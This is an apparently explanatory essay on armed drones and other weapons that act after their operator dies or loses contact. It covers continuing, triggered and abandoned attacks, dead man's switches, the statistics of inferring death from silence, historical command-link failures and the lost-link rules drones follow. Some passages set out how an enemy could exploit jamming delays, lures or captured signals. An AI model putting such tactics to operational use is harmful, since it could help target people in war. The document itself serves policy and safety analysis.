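# Autonomous weapons that attack after their operator is dead or out of contact

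## When does a weapon act without anyone in control?

Some weapons keep acting after the person controlling them dies or loses contact. Landmines have always done this, and so do missiles that need no guidance after launch. Armed drones that find targets with onboard computers can search for longer than a missile and over more ground than a mine, and in principle their operator's death could trigger an attack.

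Suppose a three-person drone team in a cellar a few kilometres behind a front line launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. Ten minutes later, a shell hits the cellar and kills all three. The drone is still in the air, with half its battery left and a live warhead.

The team is imaginary, but armies do hunt operators like them. One of the specialities of Russia's Rubicon unit is finding Ukrainian drone pilots on the battlefield, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'Over 30 killed'*. The hunt reaches up to ten kilometres behind the front, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Situace se otočila. Rusové nasadili obávanou speciální jednotku a likvidují operátory*, a Czech article that relays Financial Times reporting. A Ukrainian pilot explains in the article that pilots, unlike drones, are hard to replace.

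### Three cases

What the drone does next depends on what the team set it to do. Suppose they had already marked an ammunition truck on the screen, and the drone flies on and hits it. This is the continuing case, in which the operator dies after launch and the weapon completes the attack it was given. Shells have long done the same when a gunner dies after firing, and some drones now can too. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, pilots picked the final target groups on their screens, and each drone could adjust its path after losing the pilot's signal and still detonate on impact, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

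Suppose the team had left another drone on a nearby roof, set to stay there while it received a signal from the cellar and to attack once the signal stopped. The team's deaths would then cause the attack, whereas in the earlier case they happened during one. This is the triggered case, in which a weapon begins an attack because it detects signs that its operator is dead.

An abandoned weapon has to keep working for longer than a small battery allows. One example would be a weapon that lies dormant on the ground or the seabed and activates when something passes. It could keep finding targets for weeks or months with no one responsible for it. The unit that placed it may have disbanded, and whoever knew its location may have died or gone home.

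A weapon can fall into more than one of these categories over time. For example, a device that starts attacking when its operator dies, and has enough power to keep going, will be an abandoned weapon within a month.

### What the operator decides and what the weapon decides

The operator is the person who activates a weapon and can direct or stop it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets U.S. policy on these weapons, likewise defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new text dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its main definition. The change seems to make no practical difference, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

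A single person can launch a swarm of hundreds of weapons, as Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, pointed out in *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* (Scientific American, 2020). The shell that hits the operator's cellar might therefore leave anywhere from one drone to several hundred without an operator.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its operator may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when or where, according to Anews. Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, has been able to detect enemy radar transmitters and dive on them since the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

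A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only targets or target groups that a person has selected. Under the American directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not. Diplomats have drawn much the same line in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where states discuss autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), keeps a system within its description of a lethal autonomous weapon even when a human operator has set the parameters of the target. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's September 2026 session, a formation that the attacking personnel have themselves identified counts as a specific group of targets, but a class of objects within which the system makes the choice does not, so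 a weapon that chooses this way still fits the description.

This distinction separates two cases in which a drone continues its mission after its team has died. If the team had marked one truck, they chose what the drone hits, even though it strikes a few minutes after their deaths. If they had sent it to look for any truck in a valley, they chose only a type of target and a place, and no one chose the particular truck it hits.

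Battlefields can also move a weapon across the line in mid-flight. Just Security imagines a brigade that sends a swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. May the drones now search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation? The directive gives no clear answer. A living operator with a working screen could at least look and decide. With the operator dead, the software applies whatever rule it carries, and an attack that began as semi-autonomous may finish as an autonomous one without anyone having approved the change. (A White House memorandum of 2026 told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the American wording may shift.)

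### Autonomy and recall are different things

How much a weapon does by itself is a poor guide to whether anyone can call it back. Anduril, an American arms company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which according to Just Security can carry out a whole mission alone while an operator watches and can step in. The Pentagon calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system and treats it as one kind of autonomous weapon, but the operator can call off the attack as long as the link holds and somebody is watching. In the field, the operator reportedly has even more control. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone has found a possible target, the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack.

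A pressure mine has no computer or camera, and nobody can recall it because it has no radio to receive the order. People can reasonably disagree about whether a mine "selects" the person who steps on it. The Pentagon avoids the question by leaving mines out of its directive on autonomous weapons, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) covers them in a separate protocol.

Some recent drones seem to be like mines in that they cannot receive orders after launch, but they can also search for targets. In July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators cited in IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* said that operators had sent it to the general area and that the drone then picked its own target, most likely some propane tanks. The account is second-hand and comes from one side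 in the war, and inferring the software's choice from debris must involve some guesswork. The hardware is firmer evidence. Drones recovered from strikes in the region lacked communication antennas, so they could not receive an order to stop. The crew of such a drone gives up control at launch, and the attack would go ahead even if they died during the flight.

| | Someone can still stop it | No one can stop it |
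|---|---|---|
| **A person chose the target** | Piloted drone with a working link | Shell in flight; homing missile with no data link |
| **The weapon picks the target** | Altius under supervision | Zaporizhzhia drone, as reported; mine, on a broad reading of "picks" |

A weapon can stop being recallable during a single flight, without any change in the weapon itself. In Scientific American, Sharkey describes the operator after launch as an observer at best, who could abort the attack only if the communication links still work. Jamming removes that option. Whether a weapon is recallable at a given moment therefore depends on its radio link and a person at the other end, as well as on the weapon.

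### Four ways control can end

The operator's death is only one way to lose control of a weapon. The communication link may fail while everyone is still alive, an attack may destroy the chain of command above the operator, or the war may end without anyone recalling the weapon. The cause matters because a replacement operator helps in some of these cases and is useless in others.

When only the operator has died, a replacement can restore almost all of the lost control. The drone over the valley still responds to commands, so another team with the right equipment and credentials could take it over if they know it is there. But with about ten minutes of battery left, the drone may strike before anyone learns that the team in the cellar has stopped responding. The new team would also lack anything the first team knew but had not passed on, such as why they avoided one particular farmhouse.

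If the link fails, replacing the operator does not help, because the new operator cannot reach the weapon either. Only restoring the connection or using a second channel can return control, and a drone built without an antenna has no connection to restore.

If an attack destroys the headquarters, the operator may be unhurt and in full contact with the drone but have nobody to give orders or pass on information, such as news of a ceasefire. Replacing the operator would not help, because the new one would know no more. The operator needs another commander whose authority they recognise. Armed forces can prepare for this by settling the line of succession, or by pre-delegation, which means giving subordinates authority in advance to use weapons if leaders cannot be reached. Pre-delegation keeps the weapons usable but does less to ensure that somebody stops them.

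A weapon can stay active after a war ends, even if all its operators are alive, because recalling it is no longer anyone's job. Assigning someone to recall it works if records show where it is and it can still receive a signal. Otherwise, someone has to go and find it, as people do with mines, and the state that laid it may be unable to help or may no longer exist.

The weapon may be unable to tell these situations apart. In most of them, its receiver gets no valid message. The destroyed headquarters can be even harder to detect, because the surviving operator's signals keep arriving and nothing on board registers a fault. Living operators also have good reason to go quiet, so a long silence doesn't necessarily mean that they are dead. Both sides in Ukraine try to locate each other's transmitters, and Aktuálně.cz describes pilots who keep changing their launch positions and mask their antennas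 to survive.

The Pentagon's directive lists causes of failure that include degraded communications, jamming, cyberattack and human error. It does not list the operator's death separately, but the list is open-ended, and the death presumably falls under its catch-all for enemy actions.

### Switches that act on silence

Engineers have long used dead man's switches, which act when a person stops giving a signal, whether that person is dead or only out of contact. The classic example is the train driver's handle, which the driver holds against a spring. If the driver lets go, the spring pushes the handle back, which cuts the power and applies the brakes.

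A dead man's switch detects pressure on a pedal or handle, not whether the operator is alive. On 31 January 2003, near Waterfall in New South Wales, a train driver had a heart attack and the weight of his slumped body kept the pedal down. The train derailed on a curve at high speed, killing seven people, including the driver. The opposite error, when a healthy driver briefly lets go of the handle and the train brakes, only jolts and delays the passengers.

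That mistake does little harm because the train's switch is fail-safe, meaning that a loss of control leads to the harmless state. A nearly identical switch, with a spring that closes a circuit instead of opening it, can be fail-deadly, meaning that a loss of control leads to an attack. For example, if a person carries a bomb that stays inert only while a hand presses the switch, a momentary slip of the hand can kill people.

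A triggered weapon, one that attacks because it has inferred its operator's death, would be a fail-deadly dead man's switch that also searches for targets. There is no publicly documented case of a conventional weapon that does this.

Several real devices come close to being autonomous weapons that attack after their operator's death. The hand-held bomb goes off when its carrier dies, but it explodes where it is and does not search for a target. The American Strategic Air Command had a system for its nuclear bombers that, once armed, would detonate the weapons on board if the aircraft fell below a set height, on the assumption that the enemy had shot it down. The Soviet Perimeter system, designed to retaliate after the leadership's death, was also nuclear.

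The likeliest candidates for a counterexample, drones that reportedly attack without a link, belong to the continuing case. Ukrainian intelligence has described the Russian V2U as able to pick and strike targets with no operator involved. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones engaging retreating forces in Libya without a data connection, though the manufacturer disputes that they were acting autonomously, as Just Security notes. Even if all these drones did choose their own targets, somebody had sent them to attack, and they would have attacked whether or not that person lived. A secret programme could exist without leaving any public trace, so the lack of a counterexample in the public record is stronger evidence about what armies have openly used than about what they have tried.

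The best-known fictional version is *Daemon*, a novel that Daniel Suarez first self-published in 2006. Matthew Sobol, a celebrated programmer and games executive who is dying of brain cancer, writes a program that spreads across many computers and stays dormant until his obituary appears. Its first task is then to have other programmers killed. The program can detect Sobol's death more easily than the drone on the roof could detect its operator's, because an obituary reports that a named person has died, whereas the drone would have only the loss of a signal.

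## Can a machine tell that its operator is dead?

The drone on the roof can detect only that it has lost the signal, and the team's death is one possible cause. The enemy may be jamming the frequency, the transmitter may have failed, or somebody may have dropped the control unit while running for cover. The team may also be hiding with the radio off or have been captured.

Communications can fail without enemy action. Fishing trawlers cut undersea cables that served American missile-warning radars in the early 1960s, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official military history of the radar network. During a solar storm in 1967, American commanders were putting extra aircraft on "ready to launch" status while Air Force space-weather officers tried to convince them that the Sun was causing the trouble, a physicist who studied the incident told CBS News.

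A transmitter with its own battery may also keep broadcasting from the cellar for hours after everyone there has died, much as the dead driver's weight held down the pedal at Waterfall.

Other signs of death can also appear while the operator is alive. For example, a programmer at the manufacturer Eaton wrote sabotage code that ran when the company disabled his account, which it did because he had lost his job, not because he had died.

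Computer scientists know the problem from networks, where one machine often has to decide whether another has crashed. Usually, every machine sends a short "heartbeat" message at regular intervals, and if several fail to arrive, the other machines treat the sender as dead. But a slow machine also misses its heartbeats, and according to *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022), it is impossible to tell a slow machine from a crashed one when there is no limit on how slow a working machine can be.

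Two computer scientists, Chandra and Toueg, proposed a way to cope with this. Their "failure detector" is a component that continually estimates which machines have failed, and its estimate may be wrong. The detector is said to "suspect" a machine, a term that *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains as a reminder that the output is only a hint. Much of their work concerned how unreliable the hints could be and still be useful. They can be surprisingly unreliable. Under suitable conditions, a network can still reach agreement if the detector eventually stops suspecting at least one healthy machine.

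Networks can tolerate so many mistakes because a false suspicion usually does little harm, and the other machines can drop it when the slow one replies. A weapon that attacks on a false suspicion cannot undo the attack.

### What silence is worth as evidence

One can calculate how strongly an operator's silence suggests death using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

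Suppose that in peacetime an operator has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying on any given day. The chance of a long outage with the operator alive is 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that death always brings silence. The rule divides the chance of a silence caused by death by the chance of a silence from any cause:

P(dead, given silence) = 0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.01

So when an operator goes silent, the probability that they are dead is about 1%. In a million days of operation, deaths would cause about 10 silences and outages about 1,000, and a weapon that attacked after every silence would be wrong about the operator's death about 99 times in 100.

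The outage rate has some anecdotal support. John Noonan, who served on American nuclear missile crews, recalled losing contact with a single missile "maybe three or four times" in 300 day-long shifts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A launch control centre normally controls ten missiles, so his crews lost contact about once in every 750 to 1,000 missile-days. This is one man's recollection, and some of those losses may have been brief.

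Adding a second kind of evidence could make the inference more reliable. The Soviet Perimeter system, for example, reportedly combined a check on communications with sensors for nuclear explosions. Suppose a second sensor always responds when the operator dies, and gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. If its false alarms are independent of outages, it will give a false alarm during only about 1 of the 1,000 outages. It will also respond to all 10 deaths, so when both signals are present, the probability that the operator is dead rises to 10 in 11, or about 91%.

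This is a large improvement, though a weapon that relied on it would still attack in error about one time in eleven. The improvement also depends on the two failures being independent. Suppose one outage in ten also trips the sensor, perhaps because a single power cut disturbs both. Then 100 of the 1,000 outages produce a false alarm, and the probability falls to about 9%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. Ordinary testing could easily miss it, because the sensor may work perfectly whenever the radio link is up.

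| Illustrative case, per million operator-days | Operator dead | Operator alive, same readings | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace, silence alone | 10 | 1,000 | about 1% |
| Peace, silence and an independent sensor | 10 | 1 | about 91% |
| Peace, silence and a sensor that one outage in ten also trips | 10 | 100 | about 9% |
| War, silence alone | 10,000 | 200,000 | about 5% |

Even in wartime, a silent operator may be more likely to be alive than dead. The last row assumes a daily chance of death of 1%, which is a thousand times the peacetime figure. But jamming, damaged equipment and deliberate radio silence are also far more common in war. If there is a 20% chance each day of an outage with the operator alive, the probability that a silent operator is dead is only about 5%. An army with 1,000 such weapons would have roughly 10 operator deaths every day, and 200 silences from operators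 who are still alive.

In wartime, the probability that the operator is dead would reach about 98% with an independent second sensor, but only about 33% with one that shares a tenth of the outages. The lower figure seems more relevant on a battlefield, since a shell that lands near the cellar can break the antenna and set off a sensor without killing anyone.

### Backups that fail together

In November 1961 the United States briefly faced this kind of inference with nuclear weapons. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the country's nuclear bombers, had its headquarters in Omaha, Nebraska. At 5 a.m., lights on a signal board there showed that something was wrong with the radars that watched the Arctic for Soviet missiles. An attack might well have begun by destroying those radars. When the officers tried to check with air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, those lines were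 dead as well. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), an article in The Washington Star, gave the first public account but no exact date. Later accounts put the incident on 24 November.

The circuits had duplicates and even triplicates, so in theory they could not all fail together. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, officers feared an attack because they were unlikely to lose contact with both places at once. General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, ordered his alert bombers to the runways but did not let them take off. Contact returned after just over four minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists also credits the crew of a bomber circling over Thule, Greenland, who reached the radar station there by radio. Fryklund's article does not mention this flight.

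The backup lines all ran together at one point, and the fault was there. The Pentagon would not publish the exact cause in 1962, and later accounts place it in Colorado but differ over the part. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames a single AT&T switch, and adds that the company had assured the government that it had provided redundant circuits when it had not. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation has a list of nuclear false alarms that follows Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* where sources disagree, and it attributes the failure to an overheated motor at a relay station. These may be descriptions of the same breakdown. (The list is wrong to include Fylingdales, in England, among the radar sites that SAC lost. Only Thule and Clear, in Alaska, were working in 1961, and Ray dates the start of operations at Fylingdales to September 1963.)

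Ray describes two routes from Thule to Colorado Springs. One used 1,950 miles of undersea cable to Newfoundland and then continued overland. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and came south through Labrador, and it had been fully operational for only ten weeks. If a trawler cut the cable, the radio route could still carry the data. But the radar data went through Colorado Springs before reaching Omaha, so having a second route from Thule did not protect against a fault in Colorado.

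SAC's officers had treated two silences as two pieces of evidence when they were only one. Other information helped save the situation. Intelligence had reported no Soviet preparations for a strike and judged that the Soviet Union had only enough missiles and bombers to wound the United States. The officers could also respond in stages. Even if Power had sent the bombers off, they would have turned back unless they received a further order, and Fryklund reported that this would have left at least two hours for checks. A machine that attacks after a fixed period of silence would have no such stages unless its designers added them, and the later stages would need the communications that had just failed.

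By 1965 the United States had sensors that could in principle distinguish a broken line from a bomb. The "bomb alarms" near cities and military sites normally showed green at command posts. They turned yellow if the sensor lost contact, and red if it detected the flash of a nuclear explosion, which it could report before the blast arrived. In November 1965 a power failure blacked out much of the northeastern United States, and every alarm in the area should have turned yellow. Two of them, in different cities, turned red because of circuit errors, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning went on full alert, though the military apparently did not. These alarms closely match the sensor in the third row of the table, because the outage produced the false confirmation.

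Sensors can detect an event correctly and still mislead people about its cause. In January 1968 the Thule radar station was linked to air defence headquarters by direct radio, a bomb alarm, and a radio relay through a B-52 bomber flying nearby. The bomber caught fire, the crew baled out, and it crashed on the ice seven miles offshore with nuclear weapons on board. Their conventional explosives went off but caused no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion would have turned the alarm red and probably cut both radio links. The instruments would all have been working properly, but together they would have indicated a successful attack on the base.

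### Fifty missiles in 2010

Modern equipment has not made such failures go away. On 23 October 2010, crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal communication with 50 Minuteman III nuclear missiles for nearly 45 minutes, according to Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, a military press report. They were one-ninth of the country's land-based nuclear missiles. (Cronk places 450 missiles at the base, which was the total for the whole country. The base had 150, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon*.)

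The squadron's five launch control centres share a network and take turns using it to query each missile about its condition. The crews lost normal contact because one centre began transmitting in the wrong time slot, not because a line had been cut. The queries collided, which Air & Space Forces Magazine likened to 50 people trying to talk on one walkie-talkie frequency. Normal contact returned after the crews isolated that centre and shut it down, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command said in the magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*.

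According to *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (Pessin, 2010), early reports blamed a faulty circuit board, and the same type of part had failed at two other missile control centres in the late 1990s. The Union of Concerned Scientists says investigators later found a circuit card that had been installed improperly during routine maintenance. In either case, one bad component disrupted five control centres, four of which would have looked like backups on a diagram.

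The Air Force denied that there had been an outright outage, and the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reported officials' assurance that backup systems could still have launched the missiles. Security forces had to visit all 50 launch sites to establish that there was no sign of sabotage. The inspections took several hours, far longer than the loss of contact.

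Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, thought the more important problem, missed in the debate about readiness, was that the underground centres had lost their ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch for most of an hour. This problem matters even more for a weapon that attacks when it loses contact with its operator, because the fault that starts the attack may also block the order to stop it.

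### How long should the machine wait?

Waiting keeps the machine from mistaking the shortest outages for its operator's death. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the peacetime operator loses contact for more than a minute once every 10 days, for more than an hour once every 100 days, and for more than a day once every 1,000 days. The probability that the operator is dead is then about 0.01% after a minute of silence, 0.1% after an hour, and 1% after a day. A machine that waited a full day before concluding that its operator was dead would still very probably be wrong.

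Counting each missed message as new evidence that the operator is dead doesn't help, because a jammer that blocks one message will usually block the next hundred too.

Designers of failure detectors face the same choice. They want the detector to catch every crash, which *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) calls completeness, and to avoid suspecting healthy machines. A longer timeout makes the detector less likely to suspect a machine that is only slow, but it also delays the detection of dead ones.

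In October 2018, maintenance work broke the connection between two data centres run by the software company GitHub for 43 seconds. During the break, GitHub's cluster management software promoted replacement databases on the other side of the United States, and each side ended up with some data that the other lacked, according to BYU's *October 21 post-incident analysis*, a summary of the company's own account. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) reported 24 hours and 11 minutes of degraded service. If the software had waited one minute before acting, the connection would have been restored. GitHub lost no user data in the end, and its staff could reconcile the conflicting records by hand, but an attack on people cannot be repaired in this way.

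A wait that is long enough to be fairly safe may leave the weapon with nothing useful to do. In 1961, Soviet missiles could have landed within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic. A one-hour wait would have outlasted both the four-minute silence of that year and the 45-minute disruption of 2010, but in a real attack it would have ended long after the missiles had landed. Similarly, while the drone on the roof waits, its battery runs down and the ammunition truck that its team cared about drives away.

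When outages are accidental, designers can choose a delay that balances the risk of attacking while the operators are alive against the risk of waiting too long after they are dead. This is much harder against an enemy, who can cause whichever error is more useful. If the delay is short, the enemy can set off the attack by jamming the link for slightly longer than the delay. It could do this when its own vehicles have left and refugees are on the road, or during a ceasefire, so that the other side appears to have broken it. If the delay is long, the enemy can kill the operators and use the remaining time to find the weapon or finish its assault. Keeping the delay secret would help for a while, but an enemy that captured one of the weapons, or watched several of them, could probably work it out.

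An enemy who captures an operator may also be able to send a valid signal. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA, was to warn it of an imminent Soviet attack by telephoning twice, one minute apart, and only blowing into the receiver. The CIA received this signal on 2 November 1962, eleven days after the Soviet authorities had arrested him. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, it is still unclear whether he had told his captors what the signal meant. If a weapon is set to attack when its operator dies, captors could keep it idle for as long as they liked by sending the signal of a living operator.

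## What can a weapon do when it loses contact, and what does each choice cost?

Engineers say an uncrewed system has a lost link when it no longer receives its operator's signals, and they have to decide before launch what it will do next. A drone that cannot tell whether its operator is dead or jammed needs the same rule for both cases. That rule applies whether a shell has killed a team in a cellar or the team has switched off its radio for five minutes to hide.

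Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on weapons policy at the Pentagon, described some of the options in Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), the transcript of a talk about his book of the same name. If an enemy jams a combat drone far inside contested territory, the drone could return home, or keep taking pictures but drop no weapons. It could attack targets that people planned in advance, as a cruise missile does, or also attack new ones it finds. Whatever militaries prefer, he said, they will have to program some response. A drone could also land, circle until the link returns, or make itself harmless.

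### Coming home

Returning is the natural default for an unarmed aircraft because the owner gets it back, but it works less well for a flying bomb. In the cellar example, the drone would turn away from the ammunition truck and fly back to its launch point with a live warhead. Nobody there could disarm it, and the people closest to it would probably be medics digging out the team.

If the drone flies home when it loses contact, the truck survives and the enemy can see where the drone came from. A unit like Rubicon, which hunts drone pilots, could jam a drone and follow it home. Setting the return point in an empty field would protect the pilots, but somebody would then have to fetch an armed drone. The drone may also be unable to find its way back, because an enemy that jams the control link may jam satellite navigation as well.

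The return rule is software, and it can fail without enemy interference. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. The operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter should have flown back to base, but instead it flew about 20 nautical miles northwest, into the restricted airspace around Washington, according to FlightGlobal (2010). AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy commander as saying that the automatic return "did not happen as planned".

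Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who was responsible for the country's air defences, had to consider whether to shoot down the Fire Scout helicopter or let it run out of fuel and hope it crashed in a farmer's field. According to Agence France-Presse's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010), his command was about to scramble F-16 fighters when the operators regained control after 20 minutes. But the Navy said the helicopter never came within 40 miles of the capital, and Winnefeld said commanders had not been close to shooting it down.

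The Navy blamed a software anomaly, restricted the aircraft's operations and wrote a fix. (The Navy said the helicopter was supposed to return when it lost contact, which seems more reliable than what Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) reported, that it was supposed to circle.) By then the Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours. Crews are presumably in contact with their aircraft for most flying hours, so a fleet can fly many hours without often testing its lost-link rule.

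The operator recovered the Fire Scout by switching to another ground control station, so the aircraft could evidently still respond to commands. If the first crew had died, a second crew at that station could presumably have recovered it, provided they knew about the problem. Recovery isn't always possible. Engadget notes that in September 2009 the US Air Force had to bring down one of its own Reaper drones over Afghanistan.

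### Landing or waiting

Landing on the spot gets the drone out of the air quickly, but leaves it for whoever reaches it first. In the cellar example, the warhead would still be live, and a farmer or children might find it. Enemy soldiers might also find it, and they could use the explosives or take the drone apart to learn how it behaves when it loses contact.

Even unarmed drones are worth capturing. Scharre's *Army of None* recounts how the United States lost control of a stealth drone that ended up at an Iranian base. The United States eventually confirmed that the drone was American, but American sources rejected a claim that hackers had taken it. If drones land whenever they lose contact, an enemy can capture them without hacking by jamming them over its own territory and collecting them after they land.

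Waiting in the air suits short interruptions best. A drone that circles for two minutes can resume its mission when the jamming stops, and the delay gives a replacement team some time to take over. But the drone stays visible and uses power while circling. The drone in the cellar example has about ten minutes of battery left, so an enemy can outlast it by jamming for that long. Its designers still have to decide what it does when the battery is nearly empty.

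### Finishing the attack

Militaries have long accepted weapons that finish an attack without further contact with their operators. A fire-and-forget weapon, for example, homes in on its target by itself after launch. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, counts eight decades of American weapons that carry out at least part of an attack on their own. He describes the Fido torpedo, which entered combat in May 1943 and used underwater microphones to find and follow German submarines.

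If a weapon is designed to continue its attack after losing contact, the operator's death does not change what it does. A pilot who fires a HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar signals, has to aim it at a known or likely radar. The missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and if the pilot dies in the second minute, it still goes where the pilot aimed it.

The attack mostly endangers people who reach the target after the operator has chosen it. An ambulance could stop beside the ammunition truck, or the truck's driver could get out and surrender. A ceasefire could begin while the weapon is in the air, though this is unlikely within four minutes. The enemy cannot stop the attack by jamming the control link, because the weapon no longer uses one, but the enemy can still try decoys, smoke or, against a weapon like HARM, switching off the radar.

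In Ukraine, jamming has pushed small drones towards the same arrangement. A piloted attack drone tends to lose its signal as it dives, because hills and buildings come between it and the pilot, and the target vehicle may carry a jammer. An onboard camera and small computer therefore track the object the pilot has marked and steer the drone through the last stretch. The pilot still finds the target and decides to attack it. But if the software switches from a marked truck to the van parked next to it, the pilot may be unable to see the mistake or correct it.

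The evidence suggests that how much of the target choice is left to humans varies, and that in some drones it has shrunk. In late 2024, Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* described drones in Ukraine that could target people, but only when a human directed them to. Pilots still picked the target groups in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, but the operators of the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 reportedly chose only a general area.

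It is unclear how common each arrangement is. These reports describe particular operations and models, and don't give each arrangement's share of all the drones flown. Wreckage can show that a drone had no antenna, but if it had one, the wreckage usually won't show whether a pilot was still steering at the end. Self-guidance over the last stretch is at least well suited to mass use, because it solves a problem that every pilot near a jammer has and still lets the pilot choose the target.

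### Searching for a new target

A drone that loses contact before anyone has marked a target could keep looking for one. Loitering munitions make this possible. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares two weapons that attack radars, HARM and the Israeli Harpy. Harpy can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, and its operators need to know only roughly where radars might be.

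Flight time also affects what the operator can decide. Someone launching a HARM can consider whether a particular radar stands next to a block of flats, while someone launching a Harpy can only judge whether attacking radars somewhere in the area is acceptable in general. In his talk, Scharre compared the more tightly bounded weapon to a police dog chasing one suspect, as opposed to a stray dog that roams around and attacks anyone it likes.

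If the operator dies early in a Harpy's flight, no operator is left to take account of what happens over the next two hours. The weapon endangers anyone in the search area who is near something it might recognise as a target. An enemy can use decoys to waste such weapons. It may also learn what attracts them and put lures near the attacker's own troops, or near civilians whose deaths would embarrass the attacker. The Pentagon's directive bars weapons classed as semi-autonomous from searching this way when communications fail.

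Militaries have had their own reasons to be wary of these weapons. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly a search pattern for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. The Navy never fired one in combat and withdrew the missile in the 1990s. People familiar with the weapon told Scharre that it was hard to justify launching an expensive, unrecoverable missile without knowing where the ships were. This objection is weaker for drones, because a drone that finds nothing can fly home. But drones also make it easier to send out an armed weapon just to look. Scharre warns that in a crisis, an autonomous drone on patrol could strike a military target that would be legitimate in wartime, before a war has begun.

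The best-known claim that a weapon has searched for people in this way comes from Libya. In 2020, forces allied with the Tripoli government were pursuing Khalifa Haftar's troops. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating convoys, and that the weapons involved included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and said such weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

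The passage does not state that a machine killed people on its own initiative, though many readers took it to mean that. A munition that does not require a connection may still have had one. The passage mentions the Kargu-2 together with larger, remotely piloted drones, and it gives no date, place or victim for any attack that a Kargu-2 carried out alone. The researchers also had to work largely from a distance because of the fighting and the pandemic. They relied mainly on witnesses and social media, according to Theatrum Belli, a French defence site, which doubts that anyone could establish full autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals. Undark also notes that it is hard to prove that no human was involved at any point.

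The Libyan case is decent evidence that Kargu-2s were there, but much weaker evidence about who chose their targets. The Panel's list of arms transfers to the government's side also includes a Harpy, in an entry dated April 2020. Nobody seriously disputes that a Harpy can find its own targets, but it looks for radars, not fleeing soldiers, which may be why it attracted much less attention.

The Kargu-2's ability to attack without a connection matters more to the question of dead operators than what it did in this case. If it had that ability, a shell that killed its crew after launch would not have saved anyone in the convoy.

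### Disarming or self-destructing

A weapon that loses contact endangers bystanders least if it makes itself harmless. The drone from the cellar might lock its fuse and glide into a field, or blow itself up at a safe height. But an explosion over a village drops fragments on the village, and a disarmed warhead still contains explosives. Whoever finds it can't tell by looking whether it disarmed.

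The operator's side bears most of the harm. It loses the drone, the truck gets away, and soldiers who were counting on the strike may have to face whatever the truck was supplying. This rule is ideal for the enemy, who can destroy the drone without seeing it by using a transmitter to cut the link.

### The jamming dilemma

Jamming can disarm a weapon that is designed to stop when jammed, but if the weapon is designed to carry on, its operator cannot recall it while the jamming lasts. Better software does not remove this trade-off, because a weapon that has lost all contact can only follow what its operator wanted earlier and has no way to learn what the operator wants now.

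Suppose pilots send 100 drones at vehicles they have marked, and jamming cuts off 60 of the drones in the final minute. If those 60 abandon their attacks, the enemy has saved up to 60 vehicles by switching on a few transmitters. If they carry on, most will hit what the pilots chose. Suppose also that in 1 case out of 50, something changes in the final minute that would have made the pilot abort, such as the arrival of the ambulance. Then about one of the 60 drones will carry out an attack that a pilot would have stopped.

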